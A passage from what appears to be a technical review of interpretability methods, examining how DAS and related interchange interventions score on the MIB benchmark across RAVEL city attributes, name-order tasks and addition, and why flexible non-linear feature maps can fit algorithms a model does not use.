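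The random swaps also account for much of the apparent difference between attributes. DAS scores 18 points higher for the continent than for the country in Gemma-2, but random subspaces already score 11 points higher. Even so, the continent remains the easiest to separate. At the best layers, DAS covers about 60% of the distance from the random score to 100% for the continent, and about a third for the country and the language. (A non-linear extension of DAS has since scored higher on Llama-3.1, as Arad and colleagues report, though they call for further checks on what it learned.)

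DAS scores also depend on the type of source. For the country in Gemma-2, DAS did well in layers 18 and 19 when the source was a question about another attribute. Scores were generally lower when the source was a Wikipedia sentence, and DAS then found a signal mainly at the city's name in the middle layers.

### Position and identity in GPT-2 Small

Indirect object identification tests isolation on two variables that don't depend on each other. In one of MIB's sentences, Nick and John spend time at a car dealership, and the text stops after "Nick offered a nail to". The next word should be "John", the indirect object. A model can get this right by avoiding the name that appears twice, which is the subject, Nick.

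The four attention heads that Wang and colleagues identified in GPT-2 Small are in layer 7 (heads 7.3 and 7.9) and layer 8 (heads 8.6 and 8.10). One signal in their outputs is which name to avoid, and the other is whether to avoid the first or the second name in the opening clause. Wang and colleagues didn't try to separate the two signals within the outputs, but Mueller and colleagues ask methods to do so.

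The causal model predicts a logit difference instead of a word. Logits are the raw scores that a language model turns into probabilities, and here the difference is the indirect object's logit minus the subject's. A difference of $d$ makes the indirect object $e^d$ times as probable as the subject. Mueller and colleagues swapped the outputs of all four heads and fitted this formula to the results:

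$$d = 0.048 + 2.005\,P + 0.768\,T.$$

$P$ is 1 if the position signal matches the base sentence and −1 if the swap has inverted it. $T$ is defined the same way for the signal of the subject's identity. Without a swap, $d$ is 2.82, so "John" is about 17 times as probable as "Nick".

Each base has three sources with the same two names. The last two columns give the predicted logit difference when a swap inserts only one of the variables:

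| Source sentence | Subject | Place in opening clause | After swapping position | After swapping identity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| After John and Nick …, Nick offered | Nick | second | −1.19 | 2.82 |
| After Nick and John …, John offered | John | second | −1.19 | 1.29 |
| After John and Nick …, John offered | John | first | 2.82 | 1.29 |

(One passage in the MIB paper reverses the descriptions of the last two kinds of source, but its example sentences show which is which.) In the middle row, a swap that transferred both variables would give −2.73, so this source tests whether a method has separated them.

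The table also shows why doing nothing scores 100% on identity. Inverting the identity signal lowers the difference to 1.29, which still favours "John" because the stronger position signal hasn't changed. On position, Muratore and Mathis found that doing nothing scores 33.3%, since one source in three has the subject in the same place as the base.

MIB therefore squares the gap between the predicted and actual logit differences and averages over the pairs, so lower is better:

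| Method | Position | Identity |
|---|---|---|
| DAS | 2.20 | 2.08 |
| Mask, plain dimensions | 2.22 | 2.35 |
| Mask, principal components | 2.24 | 2.33 |
| Whole heads | 2.45 | 2.82 |

The square root of 2.20 is about 1.5, so DAS typically misses the predicted difference by about 1.5. This is a large error, since it puts the ratio of the two probabilities off by a factor of more than four. The error matters more when the swap is supposed to change the difference by less. Inverting the position should change it by 4.01, well over twice the typical error, but inverting the identity should change it by only 1.54, about the same as the error.

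DAS clearly transfers the position, but its score for identity could be close to that of a swap with no effect. If GPT-2's logit difference were exactly 2.82 for every unaltered sentence, a swap with no effect would have a squared error of two thirds of $4.01^2$, or 10.7, for position. For identity, its error would be two thirds of $1.54^2$, or 1.6, which is lower than DAS's 2.08. The logit difference actually varies between sentences, which would raise the error of a swap with no effect by an amount that Mueller and colleagues don't report.

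The whole-head results suggest the same conclusion. Mueller and colleagues tried 14 combinations of the four heads for each variable. Swapping heads 7.3, 7.9 and 8.6 together gave the lowest error for position (2.45) but a much higher error for identity (6.83). For identity, the two lowest errors came from swapping a single head, either 7.9 (2.80) or 8.10 (2.82). Mueller and colleagues assigned identity to head 8.10. That head may carry the subject's identity, but swapping one head also changes less than swapping several, and a small change is enough to give a fairly low error on this variable.

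### When one variable nearly fixes another

In the sentences about Nick and John, either name can appear in either position. A city's attributes don't vary independently like this, because its country determines its continent and usually its language. This makes it harder to define what storing them separately would mean.

The claim that a model stores a country and its continent in separate subspaces must mean that later layers get the country from one part of the vector and the continent from another. The country's subspace still contains information about the continent, because any vector that identifies the country as Japan also identifies the continent as Asia. A probe could learn to read the continent from that subspace.

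Whether changing one variable should affect another depends on the algorithm the model uses. MIB's causal model looks up a city's country and continent independently. A language model might instead recall that Paris is in France and then use France to find the continent. Replacing France with Japan before the second step should then change the continent to Asia. MIB would count that as a failure, even though the swap replaced only the country. Replacing Europe with Asia should leave the country unchanged under both algorithms. The direction of the side effects therefore helps distinguish the two algorithms, but MIB's single score doesn't record it.

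Huang and colleagues' results show such an asymmetry. With ordinary DAS, swapping the country disturbed the other attributes far more often than swapping the continent did. The model may derive the continent from the country, or the country subspace may hold more of the city's identity. Multi-task DAS could often change the country without disturbing the other attributes, so in those cases the later layers no longer depended on the country subspace for the continent.

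Attributes can be hard to separate for reasons other than correlation. The two pairs that Huang and colleagues found hardest to separate were country and language, which are closely related, and latitude and longitude, which are among the least correlated but are both numbers. They could separate language and continent. The same two pairs were hard for all five methods that learned from labels, which suggests that the difficulty lies in the model. But these methods all select either entries of the vector or linear subspaces, so they could all fail on attributes that are separable in some other way.

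Verbs are an extreme case because the dataset's 986 verbs have 986 different past tenses, so the past tense identifies the verb and therefore all its other attributes. On new verbs, the subspace found by ordinary DAS replaced nearly the whole verb. It changed the past tense 92% of the time but preserved the other attributes only 11.9% of the time. Multi-task training found a subspace that replaced nearly nothing, changing the past tense 1.2% of the time and preserving the other attributes 88.4% of the time.

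A perfectly isolated swap can also create a combination that no real city has. *AbsTopK* gives an example of the ideal result in which the country of Paris becomes Japan while its language remains French. If the language changes too, the model may have stored country and language together, or its later layers may have adjusted the language to fit the new country, and the final answer is the same in both cases.

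Better-chosen cities could settle part of this. Suppose the base prompt is a question about which country Rome is in, and the source city is Tokyo. The answer "Japan" is weak evidence that the subspace holds the country, because a subspace holding only the language could produce the same answer. With Vienna as the source, a country subspace should produce "Austria", while a language subspace might well produce "Germany". MIB balances its pairs by which attribute is queried, but not by whether the source city's language identifies its country, so its scores combine results from informative and uninformative cities.

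## Low scores and partly correct hypotheses

In MIB, DAS has its lowest interchange accuracy on two-digit addition, although Llama-3.1 answers 96% of the sums correctly. Either the model adds without using a carry, or it uses one that the benchmark's methods failed to find.

The algorithm that Mueller and colleagues wrote down is the column method taught in schools. Write $x_{10}, x_1$ and $y_{10}, y_1$ for the tens and units digits of the two numbers:

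1. The carry is 1 if $x_1 + y_1$ is at least 10, and 0 otherwise.
2. The last digit of the answer is the last digit of $x_1 + y_1$.
3. The rest of the answer is $x_{10} + y_{10}$ plus the carry.

For 57 + 66, the units digits add up to 13, so the last digit is 3 and the carry is 1. The tens digits and the carry add up to 5 + 6 + 1 = 12, so the answer is 123.

The main text of the MIB paper sets the carry to 1 only when the units digits sum to more than 10, which would make 14 + 26 equal 30. The appendix correctly sets it to 1 when the sum is more than 9. Half of the benchmark's pairs flip the carry, and the other half have random sources.

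These are the scores at the best layer:

| What is swapped | Gemma-2 | Llama-3.1 |
|---|---|---|
| DAS subspace | 35% | 65% |
| Mask, plain dimensions | 43% | 58% |
| Mask, principal components | 44% | 56% |
| Mask, autoencoder features | 44% | 55% |
| Whole vector | 35% | 45% |
| Subspace trained on the model's own probabilities | 46% | 64% |
| Random subspace | 26% | 26% |

The last two rows come from Muratore and Mathis, who also found that the results for this task, and no other, differ between versions of the MIB paper. The table uses the results from the latest version, which they could reproduce from the released code.

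A swap with no effect passes none of the pairs that flip the carry and about half of the random pairs, for an average of about 25%. DAS averages 65% on Llama-3.1, but it may still have done worse than a swap with no effect on the random pairs. If it passed every pair that flips the carry, then it passed only 30% of the random ones.

Such a split would fit Mueller and colleagues' conclusion that the site probably holds the tens digit of the answer. That can't be the whole explanation, because a site with only that digit would pass about 7% of random pairs, those in which the base's tens digits have the same total as the source's. DAS was trained on both kinds of pair, so the site it found may be a compromise between them.

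The dataset includes sources that could help settle this. For the base 27 + 64, one such source is 47 + 64, which changes a tens digit but leaves the carry at 1. Swapping in its carry should leave the answer at 91, while swapping in everything before the last digit should give 111. The published carry scores don't use these pairs.

### Five reasons for a low score

A low score could mean that the model has no carry, but there are at least four other explanations.

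| Explanation | Evidence that would support it |
|---|---|
| The model doesn't compute a carry | A different algorithm correctly predicts swaps that the carry gets wrong |
| It computes the carry elsewhere, or across several tokens | Swaps work inside a layer, at another token, or at several tokens at once |
| It stores the carry in a non-linear form | A non-linear map works on new sums but fails on comparable models that don't compute a carry |
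| It reads and writes numbers digit by digit | Swaps change the tens digit correctly but spoil a later digit |
| The search missed the carry | Another search finds a better subspace of the same size at the same site |

In Gemma-2, DAS missed a better subspace. Muratore and Mathis found one that scored 46%, compared with 35% for DAS, using the same number of directions (16). But 46% is still a poor score, and in Llama-3.1 their method did no better than DAS.

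Gemma-2 writes numbers digit by digit, which may also explain part of its failure. It writes the 4 of 42 before the 2, so a swap can get the tens digit right and still get the ones digit wrong. Llama-3.1 writes 42 as a single token, so it can't fail in this way.

The benchmark's baselines search for the carry at only two tokens, the last token of the second number and the last token of the prompt. They also search only the residual stream, so they would miss a carry that a layer computes and uses internally. Mueller and colleagues suggest that the models may have no carry or may store it non-linearly. Non-linear storage is hard to test for, because a sufficiently flexible map may succeed even if the model has no carry.

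### How language models add

Two studies of how models add make the first explanation more plausible. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) examined four models, including Llama 3 8B, the predecessor of MIB's Llama-3.1. They gave the models prompts such as "226 − 68 =", replaced the output of one component at a time with its value from another prompt, and measured how the probabilities of the two prompts' answers changed.

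Only a few attention heads mattered, and these copied information about the numbers and the operator to the last token. The middle and late MLPs (multi-layer perceptrons, the part of each layer that processes each token separately) then did most of the remaining computation at that token. When the researchers kept the important components and replaced all the others with their average values, Llama 3 8B retained 96% of its performance, measured by the score it gave the right answer. Linear probes could read the answer accurately only at the last token, from layer 16 of 32 onwards.

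Within those MLPs, about 200 neurons per layer, roughly 1.5% of the total, were enough. Many responded to simple patterns. One neuron in layer 24 was active on subtractions with a result between 150 and 180 and made numbers in that range more likely as the answer. Others responded to a single operand. Nikankin and colleagues conclude that many of these small contributions add up to the right answer, and they call the mechanism a "bag of heuristics".

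To see why this would leave no carry to find, suppose that on 17 + 25 one neuron favours answers from 38 to 44 and another favours answers ending in 2. Only 42 fits both, and nothing in the calculation corresponds to a carried 1.

The researchers matched 91% of the most important neurons to at least one pattern. But they drew up the list of patterns by looking at the neurons. They also counted a match when the prompts that activated a neuron overlapped with the pattern by more than 60%, so a neuron that follows a pattern only loosely could count as a match.

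Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Arithmetic in the Wild*, found a more orderly mechanism in Llama-3.1 8B, the model MIB uses. They compared ordinary sums with questions about months, weekdays and hours, such as which month comes six months after August. For each task they trained DAS on three variables at the last token: the starting value, the amount to add, and the result.

The tasks gave very similar results. Just before the MLP in layer 18, swaps of the starting value and of the amount to add succeeded more than 95% of the time in the three calendar and clock tasks. Just after it, the success rate for swaps of the starting month fell by about 80 percentage points, while swaps of the result reached 100%. The model seems to combine the two inputs in that MLP.

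Feucht and colleagues then swapped the result between tasks. August is the eighth month, so inserting the result of "six months after August" into an ordinary sum should make the model answer 14. Swaps from months produced the expected total over 60% of the time, counting answers that were exactly 100 too high, such as 114. They still produced the correct total 63% of the time when the model had answered the month question incorrectly, so the model often had the right total even when it named the wrong month. In the other direction, inserting the result of 6 + 8 into a month question should produce February, and these swaps succeeded at least 40% of the time in all three tasks.

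The model appears to represent these totals as positions on several clocks. On a clock with $T$ hours, the number $n$ is at the angle $2\pi n/T$. Feucht and colleagues trained probes to predict the sine and cosine of that angle, and the probes worked well for clocks of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100 hours. The numbers 12 and 42 share a position on the 10-hour clock but have different positions on the 100-hour clock. All six clock lengths divide 100, so 14 and 114 share a position on every clock, which may be why some answers were 100 too high.

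Addition on a clock means adding two angles. For 17 + 25, the 10-hour clock gives 2 and the 100-hour clock gives 42. Feucht and colleagues call this base-10 addition because of the clocks' lengths, but it doesn't require a carry. They traced the computation to 28 neurons in layer 18, about 0.2% of the neurons in that layer's MLP, which form separate clusters for different clocks. They had to make the signals ten times as strong as normal to change the model's answers by moving the clock positions directly, so other features probably contribute too.

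If this account is right, the residual stream at the last token holds the two inputs before the MLP in layer 18 and their total afterwards, so the model never has to write a carry there. This would explain why swaps at the last token transferred part of the answer instead of the carry, and why a better search didn't help in Llama-3.1. The account doesn't rule out a carry inside the MLP or at an earlier token. Neither study tested Gemma-2, which has to handle numbers digit by digit.

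### Finding the inputs that a hypothesis explains

A middling score can also come from a hypothesis that is correct for some inputs and wrong for others. In their BERT study, Geiger and colleagues looked for the largest set of examples in which every swap succeeded, so a single failure was enough to keep two examples apart. *Bucketing the Good Apples* (May 2026) relaxes that requirement and adds a way to describe the inputs in each group:

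1. Keep the inputs that the model answers correctly, and find a site where swaps of the variable succeed fairly often but not always.
2. Swap every pair of inputs in both directions, and link the two inputs if both swaps give the predicted answer.
3. Find large groups in which at least 98% of the pairs are linked, and put the remaining inputs in a leftover group.
4. Train a classifier to predict which group an input belongs to, and test it on new inputs.
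5. Look at what distinguishes the groups, and revise the algorithm accordingly.

The researchers demonstrated the method on a logic puzzle with six tokens and three conditions. Condition A holds if the third and fifth tokens differ, B if the first and sixth differ, and C if the second and fourth are the same. The answer is "true" if A and B both hold, or if C holds. They trained GPT-2 Small only on puzzles and their answers until it was right 99.7% of the time.

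They started with a deliberately crude hypothesis that had only one variable, the final answer. At an early token in layer 7, DAS found a direction that appeared to carry the answer, with an interchange accuracy of about 78%. The table shows what happens if that direction really carries only C:

| Base | Source | Predicted answer | Answer if only C is swapped |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B not both true, C false | A and B not both true, C true | true | true |
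| A and B not both true, C false | A and B both true, C false | true | false |
| A and B both true, C false | A and B not both true, C false | false | true |

The first swap succeeds and the other two fail. If the three conditions are independent and each is true half the time, a site that carries only C would score 81%, close to the observed 78%.

The grouping revealed the same problem without guesswork. In the well-explained group, A and B were never both true, so the answer depended only on C. In the leftover group, both were always true. The researchers added "A and B" to the algorithm as a variable, and DAS found a site for it with near-perfect accuracy. Repeating the process at an earlier site, where "A and B" had scored lower, separated A from B.

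The final algorithm first works out whether A and B are both true and then checks C. This rules out the equivalent method of checking "A or C" and "B or C" and requiring both. Finding this algorithm was easier than it would be in a natural task, because the researchers already knew the three conditions and could use them to describe the groups.

They also applied the method to two tasks with ordinary language. In the first, Gemma-2 2B Instruct read ten statements such as "John fills a cup with beer" and then answered a question such as who filled the cup. They hypothesized that the model stores the position of the relevant statement and uses it to retrieve the name. By swapping the whole vector at the last token in layer 15, they could link only 24% of the pairs.

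The well-explained group consisted mainly of questions about the first three statements and the last one, and the leftover group mainly of questions about the fourth to ninth. Gur-Arieh and colleagues had already found this pattern in 2025 by examining each position separately, but the new method recovered it from the links alone. When a classifier used the position to select new inputs, swaps within the selected group succeeded 90% of the time. When it used autoencoder features instead, they succeeded 98% of the time.

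The second task was to isolate a subspace for a city's language in Llama-3.1, using RAVEL and multi-task DAS. Swaps on new pairs succeeded only 14.3% of the time. The method found one group of mostly English-speaking cities and another of mostly Spanish-speaking cities, each with about 98% accuracy, and left the other cities in a poorly explained group. The researchers conclude that the subspace separates a few major languages but doesn't represent language in general.

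The 98% is weaker evidence than it looks. A swap between two English-speaking cities shouldn't change the language, so a swap with no effect would pass. A subspace with no influence on language would therefore also link cities that share a language, and the most common languages would form the largest groups. The Gemma-2 result doesn't have this weakness, because its well-explained group includes four positions, and a swap between two of them should change the name.

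### Combining several algorithms

Researchers can look for a different algorithm that explains the poorly explained inputs, rather than setting those inputs aside. Pîslar, Magliacane and Geiger (2025), in *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks*, did this with a version of GPT-2 Small they had trained to add three numbers from 1 to 10 without errors.

They proposed seven simple algorithms for $x + y + z$. Each has one intermediate variable, which is one of the three inputs, the sum of two of them, or the sum of all three. For each variable, they ran DAS on the hidden vectors of all the tokens at once, so that DAS could find values spread over several positions, which MIB's baselines can't do.

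DAS could isolate the three separate numbers up to layer 4. By layer 11, it could isolate only the complete sum. No partial sum fitted perfectly in the layers between, so those layers seem to hold different quantities for different inputs. The partial sum $x + y$ fitted better than the other two, which may be because GPT-2 processes text from left to right and can combine $x$ and $y$ before it reaches $z$.

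A combined model assigns each input to one of the algorithms. For example, it might add $x$ and $y$ first when $x$ is small, but $y$ and $z$ first when $x$ is larger. Inputs that no other algorithm explains go to the trivial one, whose only variable is the complete sum. That algorithm always passes, but it doesn't describe any intermediate step.

Pîslar and colleagues measure a hypothesis by its faithfulness, which is its interchange accuracy, and its strength, which is the share of inputs assigned to a non-trivial algorithm. A researcher chooses a minimum accuracy, and a search then assigns as many inputs as it can to each algorithm while meeting that minimum. Raising the minimum usually leaves more inputs for the trivial algorithm.

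In layer 7 of the addition model, combinations of algorithms explained more inputs than single algorithms when the required accuracy was between 90% and 100%. A second task used logical expressions such as "not (not X and Y)", with 64 possible inputs. At a required accuracy of 100%, single algorithms explained at most half of the inputs, while one combination explained 75% and another 88%. At 80%, each algorithm alone explained all 64 inputs, so combining them did not increase coverage.

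Combining algorithms is almost guaranteed to raise the score somewhat, because the combination can use whichever algorithm suits each input, and the score covers only swaps between inputs that share an algorithm. The size of the gain is therefore more informative than the fact that there is one, and knowing which inputs follow which algorithm would be more informative still.

### Choosing the inputs after seeing the results

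A hypothesis may seem impossible to refute if researchers can discard the inputs on which it fails. Nearly every hypothesis fits some group of inputs, and a worse one only requires researchers to discard more.

The Gemma-2 analysis used 512 prompts and linked 24% of the pairs. If those links were random, the largest group in which every pair is linked would probably contain only seven or eight prompts. A group covering most questions about four of the ten positions would contain far more. Reporting the group's size, as Pîslar and colleagues do with their measure of strength, therefore answers part of the objection.

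The claim "The model uses position for the first three statements and the last" also applies to prompts outside the original group, so swaps on new prompts could refute it. The 90% accuracy on new prompts is therefore much better evidence than the accuracy within the original group. Pîslar and colleagues couldn't run this check on their addition task, because their analysis already included all 1,000 possible inputs.

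But testing on new inputs doesn't reveal a swap that has no effect. Such a swap links any two inputs with the same value of the variable, so the method would find one group for each value. A classifier could learn to recognise those values, and swaps within each group would still succeed on new inputs. The same problem affects the leftover group in the logic puzzle, where A and B are both true and the answer is always "true". Researchers can detect it by calculating the do-nothing floor separately for each group. In a group of English-speaking cities, the floor is 100%, so no score there could support the hypothesis.

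Even a group with a low floor can support the wrong variable. Suppose a site in Llama-3.1 holds every digit of the answer except the last, and a researcher tests it for the carry. Swaps would succeed between 17 + 25 and 11 + 21, because the tens digits add up to 3 in both and only the carry differs. They would fail between 17 + 25 and 30 + 47, where the tens digits add up to different totals. The method would produce a separate group for each total, and within each group the carry would appear to explain the model perfectly, including on new sums. Only the failures between groups would show that the site also holds information about the tens digits.

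## Feature maps flexible enough to fit any algorithm

DAS can only rotate a hidden vector before swapping some of its coordinates, so it would miss a carry that Llama-3.1 stores in a non-linear form. A more flexible feature map could capture such a carry, and the theory of causal abstraction allows one if it is invertible. The map must be invertible so that the researcher can convert the altered coordinates back into a hidden vector. But if invertibility is the only requirement, researchers may learn nothing about the model from a perfect score.

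Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that, under five assumptions, for any network that performs a task and any algorithm for the same task, some invertible map makes the two agree on every swap.

### The five assumptions

1. **The inputs are countable.** It must be possible to list them one after another, even if the list never ends. This holds for text, because every text is a finite string of tokens from a finite vocabulary.
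2. **Different inputs give different hidden vectors at every layer.** No layer loses any information about the input. Sutter and colleagues prove that a transformer with random weights almost certainly has this property, if rounding is ignored. They also checked 1.28 million inputs to a small trained network, repeated the check with ten random seeds, and found no two inputs with the same vector.
3. **Every answer is reachable from every layer.** For each possible answer, some hidden vector makes the later layers produce it. A language model can in theory have tokens that it could never output, but earlier research suggests that this is rare in practice.
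4. **The network is large enough.** It needs enough layers to hold the algorithm's variables in the right order, an entry for each variable, and a spare entry in each layer.
5. **The network answers every input correctly.**

The five conditions are mild, and none of them concerns how the network reaches its answers. A network that has only memorised a table of answers can meet them all.

### A map that does the adding

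A table with two sums can illustrate the proof. Suppose a toy network stores an answer and a serial number for each sum and never computes a carry. Its hidden vector is (42, 1) for 17 + 25 and (77, 2) for 30 + 47, and its output layer prints the first entry.

A researcher who wants to find a carry anyway can build a map with two new coordinates and label the first one "carry":

1. Map (42, 1) to (1, 1) and (77, 2) to (2, 2). Each coordinate now identifies the sum by itself. The first sum has a carry and the second doesn't, so the coordinate labelled "carry" does determine the carry.
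2. Swap the first coordinate between the two runs. This gives (2, 1) and (1, 2), which no input produces.
3. Choose where the inverse map sends these two new points. Nothing in the network constrains the choice, so send each to a hidden vector that prints the counterfactual label.

| New coordinates | Where they come from | Hidden vector after mapping back | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 17 + 25, no swap | (42, 1) | 42 |
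| (2, 2) | 30 + 47, no swap | (77, 2) | 77 |
| (2, 1) | 17 + 25 with the other sum's "carry" | (32, 0) | 32 |
| (1, 2) | 30 + 47 with the other sum's "carry" | (87, 0) | 87 |

Interchange accuracy is 100%, but only because the researcher worked out 32 and 87 and wrote them into the map. The researcher could "find" the tens digit of the answer instead by changing the last two outputs to 72 and 47, and the accuracy would again be 100%.

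The general proof follows the same steps for all inputs at once. A countable set of inputs produces a countable set of hidden vectors, while a single coordinate can take uncountably many values, so some map lets each coordinate alone identify the hidden vector. After a swap, the swapped-in coordinates encode the source's value of the variable and the spare coordinate still encodes everything about the base, which together determine the algorithm's answer.

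The third assumption implies that some hidden vector produces that answer. Because networks are continuous, all the vectors close to it produce the same answer, so the map can send each altered point to a different vector and stay invertible. The fifth assumption is needed for runs without a swap, in which the map and its inverse cancel out and the network gives its own answer.

A rotation couldn't do this in the toy network, because swapping along any single direction would make the network print a number between about 42 and 77, never 32 or 87. Sutter and colleagues also note that their result doesn't extend to linear maps.

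The theorem also shows only that a map exists. Gradient descent might never find it, and a map that amounts to a lookup table might fail on any input outside the table. How serious the problem is in practice depends on what maps can learn.

### Networks that can't perform the task

Sutter and colleagues replaced the rotation in DAS with a reversible network, a neural network whose layers can each be undone exactly. Adding or widening layers makes the map more flexible. They trained these maps with the usual DAS loss and scored them on new swaps.

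Their first experiment repeated the equality task from the original DAS paper, in which a small network compares two pairs of objects. They used 1.28 million swaps for training and 10,000 for testing. With a linear map, accuracy for the two-variable algorithm fell substantially in the third layer, which suggests that the variables become harder to separate there. With a ten-layer reversible network, accuracy was close to perfect in all three layers. A researcher's conclusion about where the network keeps its variables would therefore depend on the map.

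They then tried the same search on a network with random weights. In the best of five runs, the most flexible map exceeded 80% accuracy in the first layer, compared with about 50% by chance. The untrained network doesn't compare the objects in any useful way, so the map must have supplied most of the comparison.

One hypothesis still failed. Accuracy for the algorithm that stores the identity of the first object stayed near 50% with every kind of map, although the theorem implies that a perfect map exists. When Sutter and colleagues used only 1,000 training swaps, the reversible network fitted more than 99% of them. With the full training set, it never got above 55%, even on the swaps it was trained on. They conclude that the map was probably too small to fit such a complicated function. So a good hypothesis could be distinguished from a bad one using this flexible map, but perhaps not using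 a larger one.

The second experiment used language models from the Pythia family, with 31 million to 410 million parameters, and sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to". The right continuation is "Juana". The algorithm's only variable is whether the names come in the order ABAB or ABBA. Here the order is ABBA, because Kristi is both the second and the third name. The researchers swapped this variable at the middle layer and checked which of the two names the model gave a higher probability.

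Only the two larger models, with 160 million and 410 million parameters, learned this task. But models of every size reached 100% interchange accuracy with random weights. After training, the two smallest models could still be matched to the algorithm, though less accurately than before.

A random network can pass this test because its hidden vector still contains the whole sentence in scrambled form. The map can learn to read the order of the names from that vector, and its inverse can learn which vectors make the random later layers favour one name over the other. This also explains why the fifth assumption matters less in practice, since that assumption concerns runs without a swap and nearly all test pairs combine two different inputs.

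Both experiments allowed only two answers. MIB requires the model to produce the right answer from its whole vocabulary, so a feature map would have to learn more before it could imitate a variable. The theorem covers that case too, but these experiments don't show how easily a map could be trained to do this.

### What changes as a model learns

Sutter and colleagues also tested the 410-million-parameter model at several points during training. The model began to perform the name task around step 3,000.

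| Map | Interchange accuracy during training |
|---|---|
| Eight-layer reversible network | Nearly perfect throughout, including before training |
| Four-layer reversible network | Similar, but with a dip at step 1,000 |
| One- and two-layer reversible networks | Perfect only later in training |
| Linear map | Follows the model's own accuracy and is nearly perfect only at the end |

The eight-layer map therefore doesn't show when the model learned the task, while the linear map shows this fairly well. Sutter and colleagues find it appealing to conclude that the model represents the order of the names linearly, but they say they can't justify this formally. The linear map also sometimes scored higher than the model's own accuracy, so it may have learned part of the task itself.

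They call the resulting problem the non-linear representation dilemma. Researchers who allow only linear maps may miss variables that the model stores in another form, but allowing any map means they can find variables that the model doesn't have. There is no agreement on how flexible a map to allow between these extremes.

### Two non-linear variants of DAS on MIB

The only team to enter the causal variable track of the 2025 competition, Hirlimann and colleagues, submitted two extensions of DAS. In the first, as Arad and colleagues describe it, the features pass through a small neural network during the step that mixes base and source. If $x$ is the vector of features, the step computes

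$$h = \text{GeLU}(W_u x), \qquad \hat{x} = \tanh(W_d h).$$

$W_u$ and $W_d$ are learned matrices, and GeLU and tanh are non-linear functions applied to each entry separately. The second variant applies only the tanh, which maps every entry to a value between −1 and 1.

According to Arad and colleagues, the small network in the first variant was active only during training, but they don't specify whether the tanh in the second variant stayed in place for the test. If the team removed every non-linear step before the test, the benchmark scored a linear map, which ordinary DAS could also have represented. A higher score would then mean that ordinary DAS had found a poor solution, and that the extra step in training helped to avoid it. The theorem would be a concern only if a non-linear step remained at test time.

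These are the average scores over layers, with the best layer in brackets. A dash means that the team didn't submit a result.

| Task, model and variable | DAS | Tanh only | Small network |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAVEL, Llama-3.1, continent | 75 (83) | 84 (89) | 83 (89) |
| RAVEL, Llama-3.1, country | 58 (64) | 70 (79) | 70 (78) |
| RAVEL, Llama-3.1, language | 63 (70) | 72 (79) | 72 (79) |
| Colour, Llama-3.1, letter | 94 (100) | – | 95 (100) |
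| Colour, Llama-3.1, position | 77 (91) | – | 81 (94) |
| Colour, Qwen-2.5, letter | 86 (95) | 90 (98) | 89 (98) |
| Colour, Qwen-2.5, position | 78 (100) | 78 (100) | 81 (100) |
| Addition, Llama-3.1, carry | 54 (65) | 53 (65) | – |

The gains on RAVEL are large, especially given how high a random subspace scores there. For the continent, DAS closes about 36% of the gap between the random score and 100%, and the tanh variant closes about 59%. For the country, the figures are about 16% and 40%. The gains on the colour questions are much smaller.

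Arad and colleagues nevertheless ask for more controls. They cite the theorem and warn that a flexible feature map might locate almost any feature, including one the model doesn't have. In that case, the map would have learned the variable from the counterfactual labels, as a probe can.

Two results in the table make this less likely but don't settle it. The small network is more flexible than the tanh alone but scored no higher on RAVEL. A map that could insert any variable into the model should also have improved the score for the carry, and the tanh variant didn't. However, the carry may be harder to fit, because a map could memorise the attributes of cities one city at a time but would have to add to imitate a carry. The team also didn't submit the small network for the carry, which would have been a more revealing test.

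### Allowing only linear maps

The simplest response to the dilemma is to keep the map linear. This rules out maps like the one in the toy network, which gives every altered vector its own destination. But success with a linear map doesn't guarantee that the model uses the variable. In the original DAS paper, DAS scored above chance on random networks with very large hidden vectors, and in CausalGym's control tasks it could produce the arbitrary pairings.

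Allowing only linear maps can also miss variables that a network does store. Suppose a network stores two digits in one entry of its hidden vector by adding a tenth of the second to the first, so that 7 and 3 become 7.3. If the source holds 2.9, replacing the second digit should give 7.9. A linear map can only keep 7.3 or copy 2.9, because there is just one direction to swap. A very simple nonlinear map that separates the digits before and after the decimal point would work.

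In 2024, Csordás and colleagues found similar non-linear representations in recurrent networks, which read a sequence one item at a time and update a single hidden vector. When these networks learned to repeat a sequence, some of them stored the items at different scales instead of in different directions. The researchers called these "onion" representations because each item forms a layer of a different size. In such a network, a low score from a linear map would not show that the items are missing.

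Not every curved representation causes this problem. Sutter and colleagues cite evidence that language models place the days of the week on a circle and numbers on a helix, but also an argument that a linear representation can have several dimensions. A circle lies in a plane, so a linear swap of that plane can change the represented day from Monday to Thursday. This is consistent with the clock positions that Feucht and colleagues found in Llama-3.1, where linear swaps of the result worked well. The case for a non-linear map is therefore strongest when a variable shares its directions with other variables, as in an onion representation.

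### Testing on different inputs

A second response is to test the map on inputs that weren't used to train it. This catches a map that has memorised its training pairs, but only if the new inputs are different enough. In Sutter and colleagues' main experiments, the test pairs were new but came from the same source as the training pairs, and maps on random networks still did well. When the researchers used one set of names for training and another for testing, interchange accuracy was low, presumably because the map had only learned how to make the network output the training names.

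MIB's private sentences for the name task use new names, so they already provide a test of this kind, and unfamiliar cities could provide one for RAVEL. A test could also change the format. Muratore and Mathis found that linear subspaces trained on capital letters also worked on lowercase ones, which would be surprising if the subspaces had only memorised how to produce particular letters.

Even success on very different inputs doesn't prove that the model computes the variable. A sufficiently flexible map could learn a general rule for addition, read the two numbers from the hidden vector, work out the sum with the inserted carry, and write the result back. This map would also succeed on new sums, so testing on held-out inputs can detect memorisation but can't rule out that the map is doing the calculation itself.

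### Running the search on a random network

Running the same search on a random, untrained network tests that possibility more directly. If the search scores 100% there, a score of 100% on the trained network is no evidence that training produced the variable. This is enough to discount the eight-layer map's result on the name task. A linear map that scores near chance on the random network and near 100% on the trained one has found something that depends on training.

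The random-network control is less useful for showing that a variable is absent. When both networks score 100%, the trained model may still compute the variable, but the map is too powerful for the comparison to reveal whether it does. Subtracting the random score from the trained one doesn't solve the problem, because the small Pythia models scored lower after training than before, which would make the difference negative. Sutter and colleagues suggest that the hidden vectors of these small models may come to point in similar directions late in training, making it harder for the map to extract the necessary information.

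Researchers would also have to adapt MIB to run this control, because its filter for correct answers would leave a random network with practically no inputs. One solution is to test both networks on the inputs that the trained model answers correctly. A random version of Llama-3.1 would then be a useful comparison for MIB's RAVEL scores.

### Charging for complexity

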